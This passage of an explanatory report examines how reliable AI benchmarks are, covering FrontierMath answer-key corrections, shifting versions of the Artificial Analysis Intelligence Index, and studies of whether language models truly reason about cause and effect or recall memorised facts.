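Contamination is less of a worry for FrontierMath, since Epoch AI keeps all but 12 of its problems private, but some of its official answers were wrong. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of problems.

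According to the changelog, Epoch corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed 5. In Tier 4, which contains the hardest problems, it corrected 12 of 50 and removed 7, so 38% of the problems in that tier had errors.

Wrong official answers, like the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, lower strong models' scores the most, because weak models would rarely have found the right answer anyway. If all 19 faulty problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4 had been impossible to get right, scores on the original version could not have risen above 62%. The actual loss was smaller. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4, a gain of roughly ten points. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of the models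 stayed broadly the same.

How much the correction affects the trend depends on the period. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on the original problems, according to a report a year later by the Chinese news site QbitAI. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected ones. These scores come from different versions of the test, but even on the worst assumption about the errors, the early model would have scored about 8% on a test without them, so the correction accounts for at most 3 of the 93 points gained.

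The same correction has a large effect on comparisons over a few weeks in mid-2026. A chart that used old scores until June and new scores afterwards would show a jump of around ten points for a model that had not changed. Epoch has avoided this for some notable models by scoring them on the new version too. Uncorrected errors in the answer key make progress look slower than it is, while joining scores from before and after the correction makes it look faster.

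OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which is a separate reason to doubt its models' results. But that access can't be the main cause of the high scores in general, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on Tier 4, higher than the 83.0% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### An index that keeps changing its contents

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that many developers cite when they launch models. The index is a weighted average of scores on about ten benchmarks. Unlike Epoch's index, it doesn't adjust for how hard each benchmark is, so every model's score falls when a harder test replaces an easier one. Epoch's adjustment counts faulty questions as part of a benchmark's difficulty.

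Astra arrived in the middle of such a change. OpenAI's announcement used version 4.1.1 of the index, and within a week Artificial Analysis had moved to version 4.3:

| Version | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 60.9 | 61.2 | 65.7 |
| 4.3 | 47 | 53 | 53 |

The drops in the lower row, eight points for Astra and 14 for Sol, came entirely from the change in the test. More surprisingly, the gap between the two OpenAI models grew from 0.3 points to 6. In version 4.2, which lasted only a few days, it was 4 points, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Astra's improvement on Sol therefore ranges from negligible to substantial, depending on the version of the test.

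Much of the change comes from one replacement, a harder edition of Terminal-Bench in version 4.3. The benchmark tests work at a computer's command line, and Astra scored 59.1% on the harder edition while Sol scored 39.9%. At a weight of 10%, this adds 1.9 points to Astra's lead. Another two points come from a test of factual knowledge, because Astra was much less likely than Sol to give a wrong answer when it lacked the right one. That test was already in version 4.1.1 with a slightly lower weight. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 9 September that Astra did worse than Sol on one component, a set of office tasks called GDPval-AA. Version 4.2 had cut the weight of agent tasks like these and dropped GPQA Diamond, a saturated set of science questions on which the two models were 1.4 points apart.

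Strong models' scores can differ more on harder tests, so the larger gap is probably more informative. But the company chose which abilities to add, and a different choice would have favoured other models.

Version 5.0 followed on 28 October, with four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general abilities. It dropped four of the previous tests and added new ones. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reports that private questions or hidden answers now account for 60% of the weight, up from 45% in version 4.3. The gap between the best model and the best open-weight one widened from 3 points to 12. IT之家 takes this as a sign that training on public questions had inflated the open models' scores. That may be part of the cause, but version 5.0 also gave more weight to difficult practical tasks, and the wider gap doesn't show how much each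 contributed.

The index's scores are misleading as a history of AI progress. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* (2026) reported that the top score was 73 on version 3 and 50 on version 4.0, which replaced it in January. By early September the best model had reached 65.7 on version 4.1.1, and days later the top score was 53. The top score therefore fell 20 points, from 73 to 53, in a year when almost every other measure rose. It fell because the index is revised to stay useful for comparing current models, which is its purpose.

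For this reason, Raschka records the date and version with each index score in his gallery of model designs. But keeping versions separate leaves gaps. When he collected the scores in early November, only 15 of his 110 entries had a total for version 5.0.

When a price index's basket of goods changes, statisticians usually measure the price change within each basket and multiply the results together. This works less well here because a point doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. The linked index would show almost no progress from Sol to Astra if they were compared on version 4.1.1, but a jump if they were compared on version 4.3. Artificial Analysis has therefore launched a separate Progress Index, which uses a method based on Epoch's to place models released since November 2022 on a common scale.

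### The review of construct validity

Fixing a benchmark's harness, answer key or weights does not show that it measures the ability it is named after. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Twenty-nine experts read the papers and recorded each benchmark's definition of its target, method of choosing tasks and method of scoring answers.

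Many of the benchmarks claimed to measure something broad, such as reasoning or safety, on whose definition researchers don't agree. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests when they compared models. Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

- define the ability
- keep other abilities from affecting the score
- choose tasks that represent the ability well
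- acknowledge the limits of reused data
- prepare for contamination
- compare models with statistical methods
- analyse the errors
- argue explicitly that the test measures what it claims to

The advice about statistics applies to FrontierMath. Two of the 43 problems in Tier 4 are public, so scores are based on the other 41, and each problem is worth 2.4 points. The 4.8-point gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol amounts to two problems and could easily be due to chance. Samples this small make estimates of the pace of progress less precise without biasing them up or down, but they matter little for a rise from 5% to 97.6%.

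The recommendation to keep other abilities out of the score is hard to follow when people disagree about what the test is for. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize treats deciding what to write down as part of the intelligence it wants to test, while OpenAI treats the loss of private reasoning as a harness defect that hides what its model can do. More data would not settle this disagreement.

Poor construct validity can bias the measured pace of progress in either direction. Shortcuts make scores rise faster than the ability being tested, and an unrelated weakness can hold scores down. The review doesn't show how often each happens, because Bean and colleagues assessed the design of benchmarks and did not retest any models. Checking a causal reasoning test for either problem requires changing the questions and running the models again.

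## Cause-and-effect pairs and the charge of memorisation

The dispute about causal reasoning in large language models took shape in 2023, when Emre Kıcıman, Robert Ness, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan published *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*. They reported that GPT-4 correctly identified which of two variables causes the other in about 97% of cases. Critics replied that the model was only repeating what was in its training data. The models in these early studies are now out of date, but critics raise the same objection whenever a newer model does well on a causal test.

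### The Tübingen pairs

The 97% comes from the Tübingen pairs, a benchmark of paired variables such as altitude and temperature. Each pair comes with measurements and a label that names the cause. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, described 100 pairs from 37 datasets in fields such as meteorology, medicine and economics. The collection has since grown to 108. Mooij and colleagues meant the benchmark for algorithms that use only the measurements.

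Correlation can't settle the direction, because altitude correlates with temperature exactly as strongly as temperature does with altitude. The algorithms therefore need an extra assumption. Additive noise methods assume that the effect is some function of the cause plus random noise, and that the noise doesn't depend on the cause:

Y = f(X) + N

Suppose that X is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and that Y is X² plus a noise of −1, 0 or 1. The noise has the same distribution for every X, but the uncertainty about X depends on Y. If Y is 0 or 1, X could be either 0 or 1, while every other value of Y leaves only one possible X. The assumption therefore holds only from X to Y, so the algorithm concludes that X causes Y.

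A second family, information-geometric methods, assumes that the distribution of the cause is unrelated to the shape of the function that maps cause to effect. If X is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and Y = X², the values of Y cluster near 0, where the curve is flat. If Y were the cause, its values would be densest where the reverse function, the square root, is steepest. The algorithm treats that as an unlikely coincidence and so infers that X is the cause.

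Both families of methods fail when their assumptions don't hold. For example, an additive noise model fits equally well in both directions if the relationship is a straight line and the variables are normally distributed. Mooij and colleagues found that some methods could tell cause from effect in real data, but they wanted more pairs before calling the result statistically significant.

Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the names of the variables, without any measurements. It scored 13 points higher than the best earlier algorithm, but the two had done different tasks. The algorithm could have worked on variables that nobody had written about, whereas GPT-4 could draw on what people have written about mountains and weather. Knowing that altitude affects temperature is causal knowledge, and the task requires little reasoning beyond it. Such knowledge can still be useful, because scientists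 normally need experts to supply it before they can analyse their data. Kıcıman and colleagues proposed that language models could supply some of it.

The format also makes the task easier. Every question has two possible answers, so a model never has to recognise that a confounder links the variables or that they are unrelated. *ACCESS* (2025) added "no causal relation" as a third answer and mixed 1,494 causally related pairs of events with 1,000 random ones. GPT-4o-mini did best of the four models tested, but its accuracy was modest. All four were small, so the results are weak evidence of how GPT-4 would have done.

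Some of the Tübingen labels are uncertain too. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) points out that Mooij's team did not guarantee them. It singles out one pair, the week of measurement and the protein content of cows' milk, and argues that high scores on such pairs are meaningless. That seems too harsh, since the protein content of milk cannot change what week it is. But a model could answer this pair with the rule "time is never an effect" and know nothing about milk. Wrong labels should lower the score of a model that judges each pair for itself. If many labels were wrong, GPT-4's score of 97% would suggest that it had memorised them or made the same mistakes as the people who wrote them.

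### Counterfactuals and short stories

Kıcıman and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on CRASS, a set of multiple-choice questions about what would have happened if something had been different. It got 92% right, 20 points more than the previous best. These questions are on the third rung of Pearl's ladder, but they are much easier than the one about the hospital patient. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that a CRASS question typically has a single premise and asks what would follow if it were false. Common sense is usually enough to answer it. The survey reports that advanced models now do very well on CRASS but warns against expecting the same in cases with long contexts and several interacting events.

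Another task was to decide whether an event in a short story was a necessary or a sufficient cause of the outcome. A cause is necessary if the outcome would not have happened without it, and sufficient if it would have produced the outcome even without the other causes. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either bullet alone would have killed him, each shot is sufficient and neither is necessary. GPT-4 was right in 86% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. This is better evidence of causal reasoning than the Tübingen score, because the answer depends on the details of the story. Such stories are standard examples in philosophy, however, so GPT-4 could have read many of them with their solutions. Kıcıman and colleagues therefore also wrote new ones, and the model still did well.

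### Looking for memorised answers

To check for contamination, Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 the identification number of a row in the Tübingen file and asked for the rest of the row. GPT-4 filled in about 60% of the missing entries correctly and completed about a quarter of the rows without an error, so the file was almost certainly in its training data. This doesn't show that GPT-4 used that memory to answer the causal questions, because it might have worked out the direction from the variable names even for rows it could recite. It might also have been trained on the same fact from another source when it couldn't recite a row.

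Kıcıman and colleagues concluded that memorised datasets alone could not explain the results, partly because the models also did well on data published after their training. But they warned that the models failed in unpredictable ways.

Sharma later co-wrote a more sceptical paper, *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025). It tested GPT-4 on six well-known causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Given only a graph's name, GPT-4 listed every variable in three of the six. This must be memory, because nobody could work out the variables of a medical monitoring network from the name "Alarm".

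When GPT-4 was also given the variables, it drew all the arrows correctly in the three smallest graphs. This is weaker evidence of memorisation, because anyone who knows that smoking causes cancer can draw that arrow without having seen the graph. GPT-4 did much worse on the larger graphs, even on two whose variables it had listed perfectly.

The team then collected four graphs that experts had published after the models' training data ended. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found (1 is perfect). The PC algorithm is a standard statistical method that works from data. The last column gives scores for the PC algorithm when it starts from the language model's graph.

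| New graph | Variables | Arrows | PC algorithm | Language model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 11 | 19 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| COVID-19, respiratory | 11 | 20 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Bus delays in Sweden | 11 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| COVID-19, complications | 63 | 138 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The same language-model method scored 0.93 on Asia, a well-known small graph about lung disease. Srivastava and colleagues attribute much of the gap to memorisation, but the new graphs are also harder. The five experts behind the Alzheimer's graph disagreed substantially, and it contains the arrows that at least two of them supported, so a knowledgeable doctor might also score far below 0.93 on it.

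The Alzheimer's result is also evidence against pure recitation. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to reproduce that graph from a list of its variables, it got no arrows right, yet the method that asks about the variables step by step scored 0.56. The arrows this method got right must have come from general medical knowledge or from inferences based on it. Newer models whose training data could have included the graphs got similar scores overall, so a model probably can't memorise a graph from a few appearances in its training text.

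*DMCD* (2026) reports similar checks on a method in which a language model drafts a causal graph from descriptions of the variables. The checks, which included asking the model to name each dataset's source paper and replacing informative variable names, showed no sign that the model had recalled the published graphs. Contamination therefore has to be checked for each benchmark rather than assumed from the Tübingen result.

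### The causal parrots argument

A model that had never seen a causal benchmark would still have read that it gets colder as you climb. Zečević and colleagues are mainly concerned with this kind of memory. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Observations alone can't answer questions about interventions unless someone adds causal assumptions.
2. Text contains statements of causal facts, which people established by experiment or in other ways.
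3. Training on text teaches a model which statements go together, including which answers go with which causal questions.
4. When a model answers a causal question correctly, this is only because the fact was in its training data and repeating it reduced the training error.
5. Models therefore recite causal knowledge and do not perform causal inference.

On Pearl's ladder of causation, observations alone generally cannot answer causal questions, but this limit may not apply to a model whose training text describes causes. Zečević and colleagues call this a loophole. In their conclusion, however, they cite the theorem behind the limit as a reason why no language model can do causal inference, which is hard to reconcile with the loophole.

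Training almost certainly teaches a model which statements go together, but the model could store them in more than one way. It could keep a long list of sentences, or learn a general rule that produces many of them, including some that nobody has written.

The argument therefore depends on the claim that correct answers come only from facts in the training data, which Zečević and colleagues present as a conjecture. To prove it, they would have to identify the process that put the causal facts into the text and show that giving those facts as answers best reduced the training error. They consider both practically infeasible. Instead they tested whether models give the causal facts likely to be in the training data, but a model that reasoned correctly would give the same answers.

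One of their own experiments is a problem for the conjecture. They told models that one thing causes a second and the second causes a third, then asked whether the first causes the third. In six of the questions, the things were invented words such as "Quab" and "Wahrg". GPT-4 got all six right and GPT-3 got none. No earlier text could have contained facts about Quabs. (GPT-4 may have seen two of their other question sets in training, because a previous version of the paper was online, but they don't list this set among them.)

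So the literal conjecture looks false for GPT-4. A weaker version is still possible, in which the model has memorised the pattern of such chains and fills in the words, because two-step chains are too simple to rule this out. But the more situations a pattern handles correctly, the less it differs from a rule of reasoning. The dispute is then about how widely the patterns apply, which experiments can address.

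The experiments need careful interpretation, however. On a related set of 20 questions, worked examples raised the score of OPT, an older model from Meta, from 20% to 80%. But OPT had mostly learned to answer "yes", and answering "yes" to every question would have scored 75%.

### Learning about causes from books

Zečević and colleagues contrast understanding, which comes from physical measurements, with knowing, which can come from reading an article. By this standard, most people only know that smoking causes cancer, since they have never analysed a study of smokers. The source of a belief therefore can't distinguish a language model from an educated person. A better criterion is what each can do with the belief, such as combining it with others, applying it to an unfamiliar case or revising it when new evidence contradicts it.

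Pearl's views moved in a similar direction. He had dismissed large models as "castles in the air". In an interview by Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, he said that ChatGPT had made him reconsider his proof that observational data can't answer causal questions. He had not considered that the data might be text that already contains causal information. He said the restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore" for such data. His change of view weakens *The Book of Why* as support for the doubt in the 2024 safety report.

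Pearl asked ChatGPT whether the prisoner would still be alive if the first of the two soldiers had not fired. After some prompting, it explained that the second soldier would have killed him anyway, and Pearl gave the answer an A+. But he maintained that ChatGPT had no causal model into which it could fit new knowledge. He said it would need the same prompting again for a problem about vaccination with the same structure.

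Pearl agreed that people also learn a great deal about causes from books, but he thought that, unlike language models, they are born with a causal template and keep updating it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *at 87 pearl is still able to change his mind* saw a smaller difference. The commenter argued that people learn causality by trying things out, while ChatGPT learns both knowledge and decision-making by imitation, so it can show causal reasoning without having acted. Pearl remained unimpressed and called the output of language models a "salad of rumors", according to a summary of a later conversation, *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl*.

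Knowing whether people have an innate template wouldn't tell us what a model can do. The claim about vaccination is more useful because a test could show it to be false. If a model solves the firing-squad problem and then, unprompted, solves problems with the same structure on topics that are new to it, it has generalised in the way Pearl said it couldn't, even though its facts came from reading, as most of ours do.

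### CausalProbe-2024

Few of the early benchmarks could test this. *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2024) examined 39 datasets and tasks and found that a significant proportion tested only whether a model could repeat causal knowledge from its training data. In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem by testing models on recent news. They distinguish "level-1" reasoning, which retrieves causal knowledge from memory or the given text, from "level-2" reasoning, which can derive new causal knowledge. If models are limited to level 1, they should do worse on events that happened after their training.

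The team downloaded BBC and Guardian articles from January to April 2024. The four models they tested had training data ending between September 2021 and August 2023, before any of the articles appeared. GPT-3.5 turned the articles into multiple-choice questions about causes and effects, each with a short background passage. For an easy version, it imitated questions from an existing collection. For a hard version, it summarised each article, extracted true cause-and-effect pairs and invented false ones as wrong answers. The table compares the results with those on three other benchmarks.

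| Benchmark | Source text | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 3 8B | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | before 2011 | 75.2% | 93.7% | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| e-CARE | before 2020 | 68.4% | 77.8% | 81.4% | 86.1% |
| CausalNet | written by ChatGPT | 67.3% | 85.7% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| CausalProbe, easy | news from 2024 | 61.6% | 71.5% | 73.2% | 75.8% |
| CausalProbe, hard | news from 2024 | 56.5% | 65.2% | 67.1% | 69.2% |

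Claude 3 Opus, the strongest of the four, scored 30 points lower on the hard version than on COPA. Chi and colleagues conclude that the score was lower mainly because the text was new, and that the models could do only level-1 reasoning.

The paper's own figures suggest other reasons for the fall in scores. Both versions of CausalProbe come from the same articles, so newness can't explain why every model scored five to seven points lower on the hard one. Scores also don't fall steadily as the text gets newer, although the paper states that they do. CausalNet is newer than e-CARE, yet three of the four models scored seven to eight points higher on it. COPA and e-CARE both predate all four models, but Claude 3 Opus scored 13 points lower on e-CARE than on COPA. The benchmarks evidently differ in difficulty, which could account for a large part of the fall.

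Errors in the answer key could be another factor. GPT-3.5 wrote the questions and then answered only 73% of the easy ones correctly. Chi and colleagues took steps to control quality, but any remaining errors would lower the scores of good models most, as errors did in FrontierMath.

Models did significantly better when given the background passages, so the test partly measures reading. Leaving the passages out wouldn't make it a purer test of reasoning, because nobody can deduce from general principles why a particular company lost money in February 2024.

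Chi and colleagues also checked whether the questions were new using Min-K% Prob, a method that examines the words a model found least likely in a text. If even those words were fairly likely, the model was probably trained on the text. The CausalProbe questions had lower negative log-likelihoods than the older benchmarks, which means they were easier to predict. This would normally suggest that a text is familiar to the model, but Chi and colleagues interpreted it as a sign that the questions were new. The questions may be predictable simply because a language model wrote them. The publication dates are much better evidence that the models weren't trained on the articles.

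A cleaner experiment would use the same procedure to write questions from articles published before and after a model's training data ended. The two sets would then have about the same difficulty, format and answer-key errors, so a gap in the model's scores would be a much better measure of how much it depends on familiar text.

In a third version, each question had between one and four correct answers, and all the models struggled to find the exact set. When Chi and colleagues accepted incomplete answers that contained nothing false, GPT-3.5 scored about 75% and Claude 3 Opus about 85%. Most of Claude's mistakes were therefore omissions. Zhao and colleagues describe an earlier study with a different pattern, in which GPT models tended to claim causal links that did not exist.

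The paper's theoretical argument is that language models generate text one word at a time, each based on the words before it, while causes don't always precede their effects in a sentence. The mismatch is real, but people also speak one word at a time, so it doesn't show that a model can't represent causes correctly. It does suggest that a model might take whichever event is mentioned first to be the cause. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) rewrote texts so that the effect came before the cause. Some models did significantly worse, especially when no word such as "because" marked the relationship. Other models handled the reversed order, so word-by-word generation alone doesn't explain the weakness.

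### Evidence from newer models

None of the four models in the CausalProbe study had a reasoning mode. Chi and colleagues asked them to write out their steps, which changed scores on the hard version by at most about one point, but this result is a poor guide to how today's reasoning models would perform.

Zhao and colleagues summarise a 2025 evaluation of models including DeepSeek, GPT and Claude. The models were highly accurate at picking the more plausible cause or effect in a passage of a few sentences, but did much worse on CRAB, where they had to estimate how strongly each of several events in a long news story had contributed to an outcome. Familiarity does not obviously explain the drop, since both tests use well-known kinds of material. The number of causes and the length of the text seem to matter more. People also disagree more about how strong a cause was than about which event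 caused which, so part of the drop may come from less consistent labels.

A reasoning mode doesn't solve the problem of contamination either. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. Most models became less accurate as the questions' wording moved further from the original. When questions referred to their subject only indirectly, accuracy in law and ethics fell by an average of 20 points. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy hardly fell, but it was low to begin with.

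In another probe, models had to fill in missing parts of the benchmark's questions and answers. DeepSeek-R1 partly reproduced the missing text in 76.6% of cases on one version, the highest rate of the six models, but it never succeeded on the version that required an exact word. The study's explanation is that the memory is spread across many related texts, which a check for exact copies would miss. But a capable model can also guess part of a missing answer from the rest of the question, so the 76.6% probably overstates how much DeepSeek-R1 remembered.

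None of these studies repeats the CausalProbe experiment on a reasoning model with articles newer than its training data, so the evidence on whether reasoning models still depend on familiar causal facts is indirect. New articles also soon stop working as a test, because the next generation of models trains on them. Researchers can avoid this problem by removing the names of the variables, so that a model has no facts to recall.

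## Inferring causes from correlations, and training models to do it

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents Corr2Cause, a benchmark whose variables are just letters, so a model can't draw on what it has read about mountains or smoking. Each item lists which variables correlate and which are independent, then proposes a causal claim, and the model has to say whether the claim follows. This requires the model to work out the causal structure itself, which the doctor in the hospital example already knew when looking for a number.

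### How correlations can reveal a direction

Suppose A and B each correlate with C. They are independent of each other overall but dependent among cases with the same value of C. Does A cause C?

The earlier example of a collider fits this description, with two unrelated illnesses as A and B and admission to hospital as C.

A and B have no direct link, because they are independent. A and C must have one, since their correlation can't come through B, and the same goes for B and C. That leaves four ways to draw the arrows:

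| Graph | A and B overall | A and B given C |
|---|---|---|
| A → C → B | correlated | independent |
| A ← C ← B | correlated | independent |
| A ← C → B | correlated | independent |
| A → C ← B | independent | dependent |

Only the last graph fits, so A and B both cause C. Researchers call this pattern a v-structure, meaning a collider whose two causes have no direct link.

The argument depends on acyclicity, causal sufficiency and faithfulness, assumptions listed in *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023). Acyclicity rules out causal loops. Causal sufficiency rules out hidden common causes. If A and C shared one hidden cause and B and C shared another, the same facts would hold although neither A nor B affected C. The input to the model in Corr2Cause describes a closed system with no hidden variables. Faithfulness rules out independence by coincidence.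 For example, if a bell rang exactly when two fair coins matched, it would be independent of each coin taken alone, even though both coins determine whether it rings.

If A and B instead correlate overall but become independent given C, the first three graphs in the table all fit, including the chain from A through C to B and its reverse. A causes C in the first graph, but C causes A in the other two, so this pattern doesn't determine which causes the other.

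Two causal graphs imply the same independences exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same v-structures. Such graphs form a Markov equivalence class. In Corr2Cause, a claim counts as valid only if it is true in every graph in the class.

A v-structure can also help determine the direction of other links. Suppose a fourth variable, D, is linked only to C, and A and D correlate. If D caused C, then A and D would be separate causes of C and would not correlate. So C must cause D. *C²P* (2024) calls this step orientation propagation. The PC algorithm, the statistical method in the comparison of causal graphs above, first removes links between variables that are independent, either overall or given other variables. It then finds the v-structures and propagates directions until it can determine no more.

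### The results of 2023

Jin and colleagues generated all 6,325 distinct graphs with two to six variables, sorted them into 2,376 equivalence classes and turned these into 207,972 items, of which 1,162 form the test set. The items test whether claims about direct causes, indirect causes, common causes and common effects follow from correlations, and most don't. Only three of the 90 items with three variables have the answer "yes", and these are the claims that a v-structure supports: that A causes C, that B causes C, and that A and B have a common effect.

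About 15% of the test claims are valid, so a model that always answers "no" is right 85% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the F1 score for valid claims, which would be 0 for that model and 100 for a perfect one. Random guessing scores 20.4. BART MNLI, a small model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scored highest of the 17 models they tested, at 33.4. GPT-4 scored 29.1.

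GPT-4 was even closer to chance than the comparison with random guessing suggests. One version of GPT-3 answered "yes" to everything and scored 26.4. GPT-4 answered "yes" to roughly a third of the items, and 21% of those answers were correct, compared with the 15% expected from picking items at random.

Next, the researchers fine-tuned 17 models, meaning they trained them further on this task's training items, and scores rose sharply. They then tested these models on two altered versions of the test. One reworded the causal claims, and the other reversed the alphabet, so A, B and C became Z, Y and X. Neither change affects any correct answer.

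| Fine-tuned model | Original test | Reworded | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.7 | 55.5 | 67.9 |
| GPT2-Large | 94.3 | 56.0 | 32.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.9 | 52.2 | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.5 | 65.0 | 47.0 |

GPT2-Large fell by 62 points, almost to the level of answering "yes" every time. One possible shortcut comes from how the team built the graphs, allowing arrows only from earlier variables to later ones. If the letters kept that order, alphabetical order would reveal the direction of every arrow, and reversing the alphabet would mislead a model that relied on it.

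Some models depended on such clues less than others. After the renaming, RoBERTa-Large MNLI still scored over 70 on direct causes, common causes and common effects. It failed mainly on indirect causes, where it missed most of the valid claims. It had apparently learned something that still applied when the letters changed, but much less than its original score suggested.

### Reasoning models with the algorithm supplied

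In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) gave the original test to two families of reasoning models without fine-tuning them. In one set-up, they used a single prompt to tell the model to use the PC algorithm and list the algorithm's steps for it. In the other, they gave the model four prompts in turn, to find the links, find the v-structures, propagate directions and judge the claim. A small program passed each result to the next prompt.

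| Model | One prompt | Four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 70-billion-parameter version | 48.6 | 65.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, full version | 64.6 | 79.8 |
| o3-mini | 66.3 | 83.8 |

With one prompt, o3-mini scored more than twice as high as GPT-4. Splitting the task into four prompts added another 17 points but used nearly three times as much text. With this approach, o3-mini identified the links without error and found almost all the v-structures. Most of its mistakes came later, when it had to propagate directions and check the claim against every graph that remained possible.

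Breaking the task into steps seems to help most when the model can carry out each step. *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (2024) turned the steps of the PC algorithm into a series of sub-questions with worked examples. According to Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, most models in that study still scored below 50.

These results are good evidence that models have become more reliable. They are weaker evidence that a model would find a valid method unaided, because even the single prompt spelled one out. An ordinary program that ran the same steps would get every item right, since the items state all the independences exactly. Corr2Cause leaves out the harder parts of real causal discovery, which are deciding from limited data whether two variables are independent and whether something hidden affects both.

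Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar report no scores for the reworded or renamed items. The two models were not fine-tuned on Corr2Cause, so they could not have learned its letter patterns that way, but the benchmark had been public since 2023 and their training data may have included it. Both models came out in early 2025, and current ones may well do better.

### Training with a reward for the right number

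Corr2Cause showed in 2023 that fine-tuning could produce a high score with little underlying reasoning ability. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026) tested newer training methods on a different kind of problem, where the question states the causal structure and the relevant probabilities and the model calculates an effect. Its 3,500 training questions cover seven quantities. One is the average effect of a treatment, like the rise from 60% to 70% in the hospital example. Another is the probability that a cause was necessary, such as the probability that the patient who recovered needed the treatment to do so.

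A program generated the questions from random graphs with ten variables. Some variables had sensible names and relationships, others had sensible names but random relationships, and the rest had four-letter nonsense names. The model was a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. After a short warm-up on worked solutions, one copy trained on more worked solutions. Another trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the right final answer and format.

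The main test was CaLM, an existing benchmark that two of the three researchers had helped create. The second column below shows the results on items that require adjusting for a confounder, as the doctor did with severity.

| Model | CaLM | Items that need adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 14B model after the warm-up | 51.0% | 39.2% |
| 14B model, worked solutions | 70.2% | 53.9% |
| 14B model, reinforcement learning | 93.5% | 86.5% |
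| Full DeepSeek-R1, no extra training | 57.0% | 40.7% |

The small model scored 27.2% on CaLM before the warm-up, while OpenAI's much stronger o3 scored 55.4%. Size was not the main limit, since a 32-billion-parameter model trained the same way reached 91.6%.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the model depended on cues. The original questions name the quantity to calculate. When the researchers reworded the questions without naming it, the score of the copy trained on worked solutions fell by 31 points, to 39.5%. Copies trained by reinforcement learning lost only about 3 points, so they had learned to recognise what a question was asking for. The best copy also scored 92.0% when the questions contained two irrelevant facts.

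It scored 86.5% on the last test, in which two necessary facts were missing and the right response was to say so. This test was easier than it sounds, because only its prompt offered "not enough information" as an answer, and that answer was apparently always correct.

A bigger problem is that the training questions were built the same way as CaLM's, and all the altered tests are edited CaLM items. The only tests from another source were three sets of mathematics problems, on which the average score stayed at about 73%. The training evidently didn't harm the model's mathematics, but these problems can't show whether it would do better on causal questions written by someone else.

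In one of the paper's examples, set in an invented world, the probability that "appearance" is high is 0.4358 when traffic congestion is low and 0.0511 when congestion is high, and nothing confounds the two. The question is whether high congestion would have made high appearance more likely in cases where congestion was low. On a plain reading the answer is no, because the probability would have fallen by 0.3847. But the official answer is "yes", with a value of +0.3847, because the solution template subtracts in the opposite order.

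If other questions of this type follow the same template, a model that reasons correctly will get them wrong until it learns the convention. The scores are consistent with this. Of the seven quantities, o3 and the full DeepSeek-R1 scored lowest on this one, the effect of treatment on the treated, with 30% and 22%, while the trained model scored 90%. But excluding it would raise o3's average only to 60%, so this convention can't explain most of the gap.

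The untrained models may have lost points because of format elsewhere too. Qwen3-235B, a far larger model than the one Chen and colleagues trained, got 0.4% on the average treatment effect, while the small model scored 59% before any extra training. This gap is more likely due to a failure to answer in the required form than to a difference in ability. The warm-up alone raised the small model's score on the probability of necessity from 1% to 79%. The full DeepSeek-R1 scored 8 points higher on reworded questions, which suggests that the original wording had lowered its score.

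### Training on small simulated worlds

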